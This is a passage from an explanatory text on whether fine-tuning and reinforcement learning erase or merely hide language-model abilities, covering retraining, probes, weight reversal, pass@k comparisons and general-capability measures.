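However, a model can also learn from the examples. A capable model that sees ten words in an invented code next to their solutions may work out the code from those ten. Examples that share the test's layout but not its subject are safer. If ten geography questions restore a model's chemistry score, the obstacle was the layout. If they don't, the model may need chemistry examples, or it may have become worse at learning from examples in general, which is a different kind of damage.

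### Brief retraining

Retraining a model on a little of the old task can bring back abilities that no prompt has brought out. In *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) tested this with invented facts, so that they knew exactly what the model had learned and when. They made up 200,000 people, each with six attributes such as a birthday, a university and an employer. They trained a new model on statements about 100,000 of these people, and then to answer questions about them. Next, they trained it to answer questions about 20,000 people who had not appeared in its earlier training.

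Within the first 150 steps of this last stage, accuracy on the old questions fell from nearly 100 percent to about 10 percent. To test whether the model had lost the facts, the team took copies of it from different points in the stage, trained each copy on half of the old questions for one pass, and tested it on the other half. A copy from the first 150 steps scored nearly 100 percent, and a copy from the end scored 96 percent. One invented person's birthplace gives no clue to another's, so the retraining can't have taught the model the answers to the half it was tested on.

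Zheng and colleagues named this spurious forgetting. They describe task performance as the sum of underlying knowledge and "task alignment", the ability to apply that knowledge to the task. The split is useful, but they can't mean a literal sum. A product would fit better, because a model that had kept 96 percent of the facts scored about 10 percent without the alignment.

The first 150 steps of training on the new task changed the weights in much the same directions as the earlier question training had, and seem to have undone that training. Later steps changed the weights in very different directions, especially in the bottom layers, which process the input first. This suggested freezing the bottom layers while the model learns the new task, a remedy that needs no old data.

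| Method | Old questions answered, percent |
|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 11 |
| Best of four other methods without stored data | 23 |
| Freezing the bottom 7 layers and stopping early | 44 |
| Replay of 20 percent of the old data | 77 |
| Replay of 50 percent of the old data | 81 |

All of these models answered more than 99 percent of the new questions. Freezing layers takes little compute and clearly helps, but it preserves access to less than half of the facts that retraining could recover. It also limits how much the model can learn. When Llama-3-8B-Instruct learned eight varied tasks in sequence, freezing three layers raised its average score from 47 to 53. But when it learned ten batches of new facts, freezing three layers from the start lowered the success rate from 62 to 54 percent, while freezing one layer after the first batch raised it to 71.

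### Whether retraining teaches the ability anew

The design with invented people works for facts because knowing one fact doesn't help a model work out another. Skills carry over from one example to the next, so a test of a skill needs a control group, in this case a similar model that never had the ability and gets the same retraining.

In *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) ran a control of this kind on small models that write children's stories. They pretrained the models to include features such as a plot twist on request, fine-tuned them in several ways to stop writing twists, and then trained them to write twists again. The control's pretraining data contained no stories with twists. The table shows the control and the two fine-tuned models that started from the same level.

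| Percent of stories with a twist | Start | 30 steps | 300 steps | 3,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained out of twists, model 1 | 12 | 56 | 69 | 75 |
| Trained out of twists, model 2 | 12 | 44 | 81 | 81 |
| Control | 12 | 31 | 44 | 81 |

Both fine-tuned models were ahead of the control after 30 and 300 steps, so part of their recovery came from something they had kept. The control had caught up by 3,000 steps. Someone who compared the models only then would have found no difference between relearning and learning for the first time.

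The percentages are rough, since each probably comes from about 16 stories. All but one in the full results match a whole number of sixteenths. The gap between 56 and 31 percent would then be 9 stories against 5. The loss on stories with twists is better evidence. It dropped within 30 to 300 steps in the fine-tuned models, and the controls' loss never got as low.

Suppose a model's French score falls from 80 to 20 after fine-tuning. Fifty examples bring it back to 75, but lift a control that never knew French only from 20 to 30. The fine-tuned model gained 55 points and the control gained 10, so new learning explains at most about 10 of the 55, and

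$$(75-20)-(30-20)=45$$

points must come from French that survived the fine-tuning. That is three quarters of the original fall of 60. The 5 points still missing may be lost, or may need more than fifty examples.

If the control had instead reached 70, new learning could explain 50 of the 55 points, and the experiment would provide very little evidence either way. The fine-tuned model might still have all its French, but fifty examples would be too many to show it, so one would have to repeat the test with five or ten.

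"At most about 10" assumes that the control learns French at least as fast as the fine-tuned model would if its French were truly gone. The control should therefore have the same size, design, general training and fine-tuning as that model. A control that is weaker in other ways, for instance because it has never seen Spanish or Italian either, learns more slowly and makes the surviving share look too large. If each score comes from a separate set of 200 questions, sampling error also gives the 45 points a standard error of about 6.

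Few people can pretrain a large model again with French left out of the training data. A rougher substitute is to give the fine-tuned model fifty examples of an equally hard language that the original model never knew and see how much it learns.

### Reading the activations

Researchers can look for the answer inside the model instead of getting the model to give it. Activations are the numbers that a network passes from layer to layer as it processes an input. A linear probe is a simple classifier that uses a weighted sum of these numbers to predict something, such as whether a story contains a twist. Researchers train the probe without changing the model's weights.

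Jain and colleagues trained a small transformer to count letters in a string, mostly the letter a. They then fine-tuned it to count the letter b, on strings that always had exactly one more b than a. A model can get such strings right by counting the a's and adding one, and it seems to have learned to do this. On strings without this regularity, it failed and no longer output the number of a's either, but a probe could still recover that number from its activations. Jain and colleagues call the added step a wrapper over the old ability. When they fine-tuned with a learning rate ten times higher, the probe's accuracy on such strings dropped, so the harsher fine-tuning had damaged the ability itself.

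They ran similar probes on the story models and, to interpret the scores, compared them with scores from models pretrained with and without twists. At the lower learning rate, none of the methods for training out twists had removed a meaningful amount of information about twists from the models.

*Heads collapse, features stay* (Lanzillotta, Meier and Hofmann, 2025) turns the same distinction into two measurements for image classifiers. Shallow forgetting is the drop in the network's own accuracy on an old task, and deep forgetting is the drop in accuracy of a probe trained on the network's last layer of features. Pretrained networks showed negligible deep forgetting even when the researchers replayed very few old images during later training, but preventing shallow forgetting took far more. These networks sorted images into a fixed set of classes, so the result may not carry over to models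 that write text.

A successful probe finds information in the activations, but the model may have no way of using that information in an answer. The activations also contain the input string in some form, so a complicated enough probe could learn to count the a's itself. This is one reason to use a linear probe and to compare it with a probe on a model that never learned the task. If a linear probe fails, the information may still be there in a form that a weighted sum can't recover.

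### Undoing part of the weight change

Anyone who has the original weights can test this by restoring some of them in the fine-tuned model. The test is informative when restoring a small part of the weights recovers most of the lost performance, and restoring a random part of the same size makes no difference. Restoring all the weights just recreates the original model, so it can't show whether the ability was lost or hidden.

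Jain and colleagues did something similar by deleting neurons from the letter-counting model, choosing those whose removal most helped it count a's. With the smaller learning rate, deleting 5 to 15 neurons restored much of the old ability and damaged the new one. Deleting so few neurons is unlikely to have taught the network to count, so the old ability must have been there already.

In larger models, many of the weight changes from fine-tuning seem to do no good. Ye, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing the Effects of Supervised Fine-Tuning on Model Knowledge*, fine-tuned five Llama models to answer factual questions from memory. Models trained on 1,920 examples did up to 14 percent worse than models trained on 240. Up to 90 percent of the weight changes added nothing to the models' knowledge, and undoing them sometimes improved the answers, depending on the fine-tuning data.

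If no partial reversal helps, the damage may be spread across the whole weight change, or the researchers may have undone the wrong part.

### Facts that disappear and come back

Palit and colleagues found that fine-tuning can first make old facts inaccessible and then make them accessible again. They pretrained a small transformer on two groups of 2,000 invented people, A and B. For each attribute, such as employer, they drew the answers for A from one half of a list and the answers for B from the other half. They then fine-tuned the model on 500 new people whose answers all came from B's half of each list. The fine-tuning data included nobody from group A.

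Recall of A's facts fell from nearly perfect to 53 percent by step 30, climbed back to 93 percent as the model learned the new people, and later declined slowly to 75 percent. In a simpler transformer with only attention layers, recall fell as low as 12 percent before partly recovering. When the new people's answers came from both halves, recall declined slowly instead of collapsing.

The team explains this with a simplified model of how a network stores facts. The input for a fact $i$, such as the employer of a certain person, is

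$$k_i=\sqrt{\alpha}\,\mu+\sqrt{1-\alpha}\,e_i$$

Here $\mu$ is the part all such questions share, $e_i$ is the part specific to this person, and $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, sets how large the shared part is. The first layer turns the input into a hidden state, another list of numbers, and the last layer turns that state into a score for every possible answer.

At the start of fine-tuning, the network's guesses about the new people are spread over both halves of the answers, but the correct answers all lie in B's half. The corrections therefore all contain the same push towards that half. Because the questions share $\mu$, this push moves the hidden states of the people in A as well. To a good approximation,

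$$\frac{dh_a}{dt}\approx-\alpha\,\bar\delta_B$$

where $h_a$ is the hidden state for an old fact and $\bar\delta_B$ is the average gradient of the loss on the new facts with respect to their hidden states. Nothing on the right-hand side depends on which old fact it is, so all the old hidden states move together. Every answer in B's half gains on every answer in A's half, and the network starts to give people from A employers from the wrong half of the list.

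The order of the answers within A's half hardly changes. At its low point, the attention-only transformer recalled only 12 percent of A's facts, but for 86 percent of A's facts it still ranked the correct answer above every other answer in A's half.

The recovery depends on normalisation, a standard step in transformers that rescales each hidden state to a fixed length. Suppose the part of a hidden state specific to one person has length 1, and the common shift, at right angles to it, grows from 0 to 3. The total length becomes $\sqrt{10}$, or about 3.2, so rescaling shrinks the personal part to less than a third of its former size. Early on, this lowers the loss on the new people, because their personal parts still point to wrong answers. Once the network has learned their answers, the shift weakens the personal parts that now point to the right ones, so gradient descent starts to reduce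 the shift. Everyone shares the shift, so it shrinks for group A too, and the model can recall most of A's facts again. In the simplified model without normalisation, it never recovered them.

The slow decline at the end has a different cause. Training on each new person also changes the hidden states for previously learned people with similar inputs. These changes differ from fact to fact, and no term in the equations reverses them, so they build up as long as the network makes errors on the new people.

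The team checked this account in the trained transformers. They measured how fine-tuning had changed the scores of all possible answers for each old fact, then subtracted the part of the change shared by all old facts about the same attribute. This removed the collapse and left only the slow decline. In the standard transformer, recall at the low point rose from 53 to 99 percent. The timing of the low point also fits the account. Different learning rates and batch sizes moved it from step 34 to step 100 in the attention-only transformer, but the model had always learned between 36 and 44 percent of the new facts by then.

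Palit and colleagues tested a real language model, OLMo 2 1B, whose answers hadn't been sorted into halves. The model recalled 87 percent of 422 old facts before they fine-tuned it on new facts with different answers. The new facts were about invented people in one run and real products and their manufacturers in another. At various points, the team removed the strongest single direction from the total change in each of the model's 112 main weight matrices. This direction made up about 15 percent of the squared size of a typical change. As a control, they removed a random direction of the same size.

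| Old facts recalled, percent | After fine-tuning | Strongest direction removed | Random direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented people, step 80 | 28 | 77 | 28 |
| Invented people, step 400 | 38 | 70 | 38 |
| Real products, step 80 | 73 | 88 | 73 |
| Real products, step 400 | 55 | 79 | 55 |

Some of the old facts came back during training with invented people, but none did with real products, where recall kept falling even after the model had learned every new fact. The team thinks this is because the kind of product hints at the manufacturer (a car usually comes from a carmaker), so the common push stays useful and training doesn't remove it. Removing one direction still recovered most of the missing facts about real products, so an ability that never returns by itself can still be mostly intact.

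At step 400, the edit lowered recall of the new facts from 90 to 40 percent for invented people and from 100 to 66 percent for products. It does not appear to simply rewind the fine-tuning, because an edited model that knew 34 percent of the new product facts recalled 88 percent of the old ones, while a model at the point in ordinary training when it knew 34 percent of the new facts recalled 73 percent of the old ones.

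All of these results come from one pretrained model that is small by current standards. Palit and colleagues expect the spontaneous recovery to be weaker on real data, but they think the collapse may be more general. They note that invented people and real products differ in more ways than the one they propose as the cause.

### Evidence that fine-tuning can erase

The same experiments give some reason to doubt that fine-tuning only hides abilities. Zheng and colleagues' retraining brought back 96 percent of the old answers. With the strongest direction removed, OLMo 2 1B recalled only 70 percent of the old facts after 400 steps on invented people, compared with 87 percent before. The missing facts may have been erased, though another method might have recovered some of them.

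The best evidence for erasure comes from models with no spare storage capacity. Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting in Language Models*, cite estimates that a language model can store about 2 to 4 bits per parameter, which would limit a model with 6 million parameters to at most 3 megabytes. They pretrained one model of this size on 20 tokens per parameter and another on 17,000 (about 100 billion tokens), then fine-tuned both on Spanish. To limit forgetting, they added a KL penalty for changes in the models' predictions on text the models had generated.

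The lightly trained model improved at Spanish without getting worse at English, while the heavily trained one got worse at English with every gain in Spanish. The pattern held across penalty strengths. With a weak penalty, every model reached the target for Spanish but forgot a great deal. With a strong penalty, small or heavily trained models missed the target even after 100 passes through the data. Among models with equal pretraining loss, the larger ones forgot less.

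Marek and colleagues measured only the loss on each language and didn't try to recover the English. But the penalty favored any arrangement of the weights that kept both languages, and training didn't produce one, most likely because the model didn't have room for both. A model that has no room for some knowledge can't be storing it in hidden form either. This matters for small commercial models, since developers now train some of them on up to 60,000 tokens per parameter. The same penalty nearly eliminated forgetting when the team trained Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, which had capacity to spare, to write Verilog, a language for designing computer chips.

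Lanzillotta and colleagues describe a slower way to lose an ability. Many training methods use weight decay, which shrinks the weights slightly at every step. In their theory, what remains of an old task eventually lies in directions that the new task doesn't use. Nothing reinforces it there, and weight decay multiplies its average strength at each step by

$$1-\eta\lambda$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\lambda$ the strength of the decay. If both are 0.01, 37 percent is left after 10,000 steps and less than 1 percent after 50,000. An ability could then be hidden early in fine-tuning and gone by the end. The theory covers image classifiers late in training, and weight decay also has an opposite effect in it, because it restrains the growth of other features that would drown out the old signal.

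### A hidden ability and a user who cannot retrain

Since the 1960s, psychologists have distinguished between available memories, which a person has stored, and accessible memories, which the person can recall. Palit and colleagues draw the same distinction. Accessibility matters most to someone who has to use the model.

Suppose a translation agency uses the chatbot whose French score fell from 80 to 20, and can reach it only through a website. The agency can try other prompts and paste in solved examples. If that brings the score back to 75, the agency only needs some extra time and longer prompts. If only retraining works, the agency can't get the ability back, so for its purposes the ability is lost, though it is only hidden for the developer, who can retrain the chatbot.

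The agency still has a reason to care whether the French is lost or hidden, because the answer determines how the developer can fix it. If the French is hidden, the developer might restore it in an afternoon with fifty examples, but would then have to check that the repair hadn't damaged something else. If it is lost, the developer has to teach it again or go back to the older weights, and teaching it again may cause a small model with no spare capacity to lose another ability.

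## One answer or many attempts

Asking a model the same question again is an easy way to get better results, since sampling can produce a different answer each time. Many models trained by reinforcement learning beat their base model on the first try but lose to it when both get hundreds of tries. Since 2025, researchers have argued about whether the training destroys abilities or whether the base model is only finding correct answers by chance.

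### Counting success over k attempts

The usual measure is pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts at a problem is correct. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability $p$, pass@k is $1-(1-p)^k$. A benchmark score is the average of pass@k over all problems.

Suppose a base model solves every problem with a chance of 5 percent per attempt. A tuned model solves 60 percent of the problems with a chance of 90 percent per attempt and never solves the rest. Their scores are

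$$\text{base: } 1-0.95^k \qquad\qquad \text{tuned: } 0.6\,(1-0.1^k)$$

With one attempt per problem, the base model scores 5 percent and the tuned model scores 54 percent. With two attempts, the tuned model almost reaches its ceiling of 60 percent. The base model keeps improving with more attempts, overtaking the tuned model at 18 and reaching 99 percent at 100. Training made the tuned model far more reliable on most problems but unable to solve the rest, and no single value of $k$, the number of attempts, shows both effects.

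Making exactly $k$ attempts at each problem gives a noisy estimate. Experimenters therefore make a larger number $n$, count the $c$ correct ones, and use a formula from the 2021 Codex paper:

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-\frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

The fraction is the share of possible sets of $k$ attempts that contain no correct one. If 2 of 10 attempts are correct and $k$ is 5, 56 of the 252 possible sets contain no correct attempt, so the estimate is 78 percent. Putting the observed success rate of 0.2 into $1-(1-p)^k$ instead gives 67 percent, and this shortcut is too low on average.

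### Base models that catch up

The best-known evidence comes from Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They compared Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 base models of 7 to 32 billion parameters with versions that other teams had trained by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. Both versions received the same prompt, without solved examples, and made 128 or 1,024 attempts at each problem, depending on the test. On six mathematics benchmarks, the tuned models did better with few attempts, but the base models overtook them somewhere in the tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, which contains many physics problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 points at 128 attempts. Tests of programming and visual reasoning showed a similar pattern.

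The team also trained Qwen2.5-7B itself and tested it on 821 competition problems that it hadn't trained on.

| Training steps | Solved with 1 attempt, percent | Solved with 256 attempts, percent |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| 300 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| 450 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

The first-try score nearly tripled, while the score over 256 attempts fell by roughly 5 points, or about 43 problems. Most of the gain came in the first 150 steps, and most of the loss came after that.

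Yue and colleagues conclude that this kind of training teaches no new reasoning and that the tuned model's ability is limited by the base model's. On the 30 problems of AIME 2024, an American school competition, the 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23. The tuned version solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved. By contrast, training a model to imitate a stronger model's worked solutions raised the score at every number of attempts.

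Their own results don't support a limit quite that strict. They trained the same base model with six reinforcement learning algorithms, and with 256 attempts per problem, all six versions beat the base model on MATH500, though by no more than 1.2 points. Three of the six also beat it slightly on the 821 problems. On part of a programming test, the tuned model solved one problem that the base model had missed but failed four that the base model had solved.

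The reward-training optimum worked out earlier would raise the chance of success on every problem, so these losses must come from real training falling short of that optimum. Limited sampling is one reason it falls short. If the model makes 16 attempts at a problem it solves once in 1,000 tries, all 16 fail 98 percent of the time, and training has no success to reinforce. Meanwhile, updates for other problems change the same weights and can make the rare solution even rarer.

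### Lucky guesses

Answers to AIME problems are whole numbers from 0 to 999. A program that guessed at random 1,024 times per problem would hit the right answer on 64 percent of the problems. Even UNIFORM, the random-output model described earlier, would pass any test given enough attempts. A base model that guesses sensibly could score much higher than 64 percent on AIME without solving any of the problems.

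For this reason, *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) counts an attempt as correct only if both the reasoning and the answer are correct. The paper compares Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO-Qwen-32B, a version trained by reinforcement learning, and uses another language model to judge the reasoning in each attempt several times. The base model again caught up on the ordinary measure, but on the stricter one the tuned model stayed ahead on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 all the way to 1,024 attempts. The AIME 2025 result is more convincing because those problems appeared after the base model's training data ended.

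They also explain how a reward that depends only on the final answer could improve reasoning. Suppose sound reasoning leads to the right answer 90 percent of the time and unsound reasoning 30 percent, and half of the attempts are sound. The average reward is 0.6. Sound attempts average 0.3 more than that and unsound ones 0.3 less, so training makes sound reasoning more common. This works only if the model already produces some sound reasoning on the problem, so it doesn't contradict the claim that the base model sets the limit.

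Guessing can't explain all of the base models' late gains. Yue and colleagues saw the same crossing in programming, where a lucky guess is very unlikely to pass a full set of tests. They also read the base model's correct answers to 25 school-level problems that it solved less than 5 percent of the time. For 24 of the 25, at least one answer had correct reasoning. The same was true for 5 of 6 of the hardest AIME problems, though that sample is too small to support much of a conclusion.

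The stricter measure relies on a judge model with 8 billion parameters, which may be biased toward the tidier reasoning of a tuned model, although Wen and colleagues checked some of its verdicts by hand. By this measure, the tuned model's advantage was less apparent on MATH-500 and AMC23, and absent on Minerva. Guessing probably inflates base models' scores on short-answer mathematics at large $k$, but it doesn't explain the crossing in every case.

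### Longer training

In 2025 Mingjie Liu and colleagues, mostly at Nvidia, proposed another explanation in a paper known as ProRL. They suspected that earlier experiments had stopped too soon and used too narrow a range of problems. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for much longer on varied tasks, and reported that it solved some problems that its starting model never solved.

*The Invisible Leash?* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025), a later study that shares four authors with ProRL, reported less favourable results for ProRL's models. It gave the starting model and the trained model the same number of attempts at each question, from 1,024 to 16,384 depending on the test. Both models solved 2,388 of the 3,404 questions, which covered mathematics, science, programming, general knowledge and puzzles. The second version of the ProRL model solved 48 that the starting model missed, and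 missed 175 that the starting model solved.

Some of those changes must be due to chance, but chance should produce about as many gains as losses, so the extra losses are probably real.

The gains were concentrated in a few kinds of task. For example, on one type of graph-colouring puzzle, the first version of the ProRL model kept its lead over the starting model through the largest number of attempts tested. On a harder type, it solved 96 percent with one attempt, compared with 12 percent for the starting model, but both reached 100 percent by 2,048 attempts. On a puzzle about counting legs, the ProRL model solved 28 percent with one attempt and the starting model 4 percent, but with 1,024 attempts the ProRL model solved 30 percent and the starting model 40 percent.

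Wu and colleagues also report that, with 8,192 attempts per problem, the starting model solved 93.3 percent of AIME 2024 and the ProRL model solved 83.3 percent. This comparison deserves little weight because AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 8,192 random guesses would almost always include the right one.

### Whether the curves really cross

Most of these studies compare curves by eye. Yang (2026), in *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real—and Why*, used a stricter standard, counting a crossing only if the tuned model was significantly ahead at some number of attempts and significantly behind at a larger one, after accounting for all points on a curve coming from the same attempts. Of nine public models tested with the usual limits on answer length, one narrowly met this standard, and none did after correcting for the number of tests. Four of the nine came from the study by Yue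 and colleagues.

The other crossings may still be real, because with 1,000 problems the test was often too weak to detect small losses. For the ProRL model, the test would have confirmed a real crossing of the estimated size only 14 percent of the time.

The limit on answer length distorted the comparison. When answers could run to about 8,000 tokens, a starting model with 1.5 billion parameters hit the limit in 31 percent of its attempts, while DeepScaleR, a version trained by reinforcement learning, did so in 12 percent. Unfinished answers count as wrong, so a tight limit lowers the starting model's score more and can hide a loss in the trained version. Yang therefore raised the limit to about 32,000 tokens and used 1,060 competition problems that did not overlap with DeepScaleR's training data.

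| Tuned model | Lead over its starting model with 1 attempt, points | Lead with 128 attempts, points |
|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR-1.5B | +7.6 | −2.0 |
| ProRL-1.5B | +11.4 | −2.1 |
| AceReason-7B | +5.3 | +0.8 |
| Skywork-OR1-7B | +3.7 | −0.1 |

The two smaller models' crossings met the standard, and the two larger models showed no significant loss. In a separate experiment, Yang trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model with four variants of reinforcement learning and tested each version on 3,000 new problems. All four fell behind the base model at around 200 attempts and were still behind at 4,096. A version trained by imitation stayed ahead throughout.

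A small group of problems accounts for the losses. ProRL's starting model solved each of two AIME problems in 14 of 128 attempts. After training, the model solved one 105 times and never solved the other. Across the models Yang studied, 2 to 3 percent of the problems the starting model could solve collapsed in this way, while other problems of the same difficulty became several times easier. On the collapsed problems, the tuned model kept giving one wrong answer, often the starting model's most common mistake.

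These solutions seem hard to recover. Yang gave the tuned model up to 4,096 tokens of a correct solution to continue, and it still failed on most of the collapsed problems. Brief retraining on other problems would be a better test of whether the ability is gone.

### Where the dispute stands

*What RL Brings to Reasoning* (October 2026) says researchers still debate whether reinforcement learning teaches new abilities. Part of the difficulty is how to define a new ability. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) says that training expands a model's capabilities if the trained model solves a problem that the base model can't solve with any number of attempts. Under ordinary sampling, no trained model can literally meet this definition, because the base model gives every possible text some probability above zero and would eventually produce any solution. As with the elicitation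 budgets discussed earlier, the question can be answered only for a stated number of attempts.

When the number of attempts is limited, it is hard to tell a new ability from a more reliable old one. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* argues that reinforcement learning builds new abilities by improving steps that the model can already do. Suppose a problem takes 20 steps and the base model gets each one right half the time. It solves the whole problem about once in a million attempts. If training raises each step to 90 percent, the model solves the problem 12 percent of the time. The model could already do every step, but to someone testing only the whole problem, the improvement can look like a new ability.

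Several experiments from 2026 found gains on problems that had seemed out of reach. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) tracked problems that a base model had failed in all 256 attempts. Some became solvable during training, but more problems stopped being solvable, so the gains did not show in the total. A few of those gains may be luck, since a problem with a 0.2 percent chance of being solved on each attempt has a 60 percent chance of going unsolved in 256 attempts. The paper also reports that training only on problems the model had failed eight times out of eight made it score higher than the base model on difficult tests when each had 256 attempts per problem.

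The effect of reinforcement learning also depends on the model's earlier training. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026), reinforcement learning after imitation training on the same questions slightly lowered the score over 32 attempts. When the researchers applied reinforcement learning to an unfinished base model without the imitation stage, the scores for one attempt and for 32 both rose. They suspect that imitation had already shown the model the solutions, leaving it less to discover through reinforcement learning.

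*RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) offers a possible explanation for why one team sees only sharpening while another sees discovery. In a small artificial world, models had to learn to change course after their own failures. When training included enough successes, they learned to do so and applied it to new rules. When there were too few, training strengthened the old habit instead. Near the threshold, the outcome depended on luck. The experiment hasn't been repeated on a large language model.

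So fine-tuning can teach a model to solve problems that its base model couldn't, but the usual methods lose more rare solutions than they find, at least in the smaller models that most researchers can afford to test. The loss is typically a few percent of problems, while first-try gains are often several times as large. Developers already act on such results. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports that its team cancelled a planned long training run after the base model solved 20 of 30 problems with 64 attempts at each and the tuned model solved 19. The paper acknowledges that 30 problems is a small sample and that ProRL's longer method might have done better.

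### Less variety in the answers

Reinforcement learning can also make a model's answers less varied outside mathematics. In 2023 Robert Kirk and colleagues compared imitation with reinforcement learning from human preferences on summarising texts and following instructions. The models trained by reinforcement learning performed better on inputs unlike their training data, but gave much less varied answers to the same prompt. Because the same training had both effects, it is hard to call the result simply a gain or a loss of capability.

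A model's answers can become less varied even as its wording becomes more varied. Wu and colleagues sampled 32 responses to each of a set of mathematics problems and measured the entropy of the final answers. It fell from 1.30 nats in the starting model to 0.66 in the ProRL model, which is like going from an even choice among 3.7 answers to an even choice among 1.9. Average accuracy rose from 54.5 to 65.4 percent. The model's uncertainty about each next token also rose slightly, which indicates more varied wording.

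Raising a tuned model's sampling temperature doesn't fully restore its score over many attempts. When Yue and colleagues raised it until the model's token choices were as varied as the base model's, the score improved a little but remained below the base model's.

Some of the missing solutions are in earlier versions of the same model. In *Temporal Sampling for Forgotten Reasoning in LLMs*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2025) saved eight checkpoints, or copies of the weights, while training Qwen2.5 models. They tested each checkpoint with one answer per question, always taking the most likely token. After reinforcement learning, the 7-billion-parameter model solved 39.7 percent of the problems in OlympiadBench, a set of hard competition problems. Earlier checkpoints had solved another 19 percent that the final model failed, for a total of 58.7 percent. Imitation training produced similar losses.

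According to the paper's abstract, 6.4 to 56.1 percent of the questions the final model got wrong had once been answered correctly, but the paper's tables give these figures as shares of all questions. The highest figure means little because it comes from GPQA-Diamond, a science test with four options per question, on which the final model scored 25.3 percent, about what guessing gives. Eight rounds of random guessing would get 90 percent of such questions right at least once but only 25 percent right in the last round, a gap of 65 points. The losses on problems with written answers, between 6.4 and 29.8 percent, are better evidence of forgetting, though small changes in the weights can also make an uncertain answer wrong without any forgetting.

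A fairer test keeps the number of attempts equal. Li and colleagues compared 64 attempts from the final model with 64 spread across all eight checkpoints. Spreading them raised the share of problems solved by more than 19 percentage points on AIME 2024, 13 on AMC and 4 on AIME 2025. On AIME 2024, five attempts spread across checkpoints did as well as 64 from the final model. AIME has only 30 problems, so 19 points is about six problems. Still, a developer who keeps old checkpoints can apparently recover some lost solutions without retraining.

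### Choosing the number of attempts

Pass@1 is the right measure for someone who can't check the answer. If a patient asks a chatbot about a dose and gets 20 different replies, one correct reply doesn't help, because the patient can't tell which it is. In the example with 5 and 54 percent, the tuned model is much better for this user, however well the base model does with 100 attempts.

Making many attempts is useful when a program can identify a correct one. A programmer can run each candidate against a set of tests, and a mathematician can have a proof checker verify each proof. The relevant $k$ is then the number of attempts they can run. If they have both models from the example, they would do best to start with the tuned model, which solves 59 percent of the problems within two attempts, and give the remaining problems to the base model.

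The checker has to be very reliable when correct answers are rare. Suppose a model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts and the checker wrongly accepts 1 percent of wrong answers. The checker will then accept about ten wrong answers for each correct one. Tests that cover only some of a program's behaviour can easily let through 1 percent of wrong programs.

People who can't check answers can still sample many and take the most common one. This works only if the right answer is more common than any single wrong one, so it doesn't help when a model keeps giving the same wrong answer. On AIME 2024, voting over 64 answers from the final model in the checkpoint experiment scored 13 percent, while voting over answers from all eight checkpoints scored more than 21 percent.

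A developer testing whether a model can still write working malware should give it as many attempts as an attacker could make, because the attacker can run each program and see whether it works.

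## When a loss is general

People who call a fine-tuned model dumber usually mean that it has become worse in general. One failed task can't establish that, nor can ten tasks chosen because the model failed them. The claim needs a measure of general competence, and researchers disagree about what to measure. Some average test scores, some look for a common factor behind the scores, and some measure how fast a system learns. A fine-tuned model can score higher than its base model on one of these measures and lower on another.

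### Averages over tasks

The usual measure is a weighted average,

$$S=\sum_i w_i s_i$$

where $s_i$ is the score on task $i$ and the weights $w_i$ are positive and add up to 1. Suppose a developer fine-tunes a base model in two different ways to answer customers' complaints, and then tests all three models on five other tasks.

| Score out of 100 | Reading | Mathematics | Programming | General knowledge | French | Average |
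|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 70 | 60 | 50 | 80 | 65 | 65 |
| Model A | 67 | 57 | 47 | 77 | 62 | 62 |
| Model B | 72 | 75 | 65 | 55 | 43 | 62 |

Model A lost 3 points on every task, so it is worse than the base model under any weighting, provided that the drops are larger than the noise. Model B gained on three tasks and lost on two, so its ranking depends on the weights. If mathematics and programming count double, B overtakes the base model, with an average of 64.3 against 62.1. The two tie when those tasks count one and a half times as much as the others. A software company and a translation agency could therefore both be right to reach opposite conclusions about B from this table.

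Giving every test equal weight favours the skills that have the most tests. A suite with five mathematics tests and one French test gives mathematics five times the weight of French. The significance of a point also depends on the starting score. A fall from 50% to 47% increases the number of errors by 6%, while a fall from 97% to 94% doubles it.

Even the verdict on A is less certain than it looks. Suppose fine-tuning had done no damage except that 5 percent of the model's answers now came in a form that the marking program couldn't read. The base model's scores would drop to 66.5, 57, 47.5, 76 and 61.75, all within a point of A's. So the format of the answers alone can cause a small loss on every task. Also, a model described as "worse at everything" has nearly always improved at something, and A has presumably become better at answering complaints, since that is what the developer trained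 it for.

### A common factor behind the scores

Psychologists have a way to get the weights from the data. In 1904 Charles Spearman observed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and he proposed that a general factor lies behind all the scores. In its simplest form, factor analysis writes the score of model $m$ on test $i$ as

$$x_{im}=\lambda_i\, g_m+e_{im}$$

Here $g_m$ is model $m$'s position on the general factor, and it is the same for every test. The loading $\lambda_i$ measures how strongly test $i$ depends on the factor, and $e_{im}$ covers everything else, including specific skills and noise. If all the quantities are on a standard scale, the factor explains a share of the variance equal to the average of $\lambda_i^2$. When the factor is strong, the choice of weights matters less, because most weightings rank the models in nearly the same order.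 On this view, a model has become dumber if its $g$ has fallen.

In the first such analysis of language models, *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (2023), Burnell, Hao and colleagues compared 29 models on 27 tasks. They found three factors of similar importance, rather than a single one, and interpreted them as comprehension, language modelling and reasoning.

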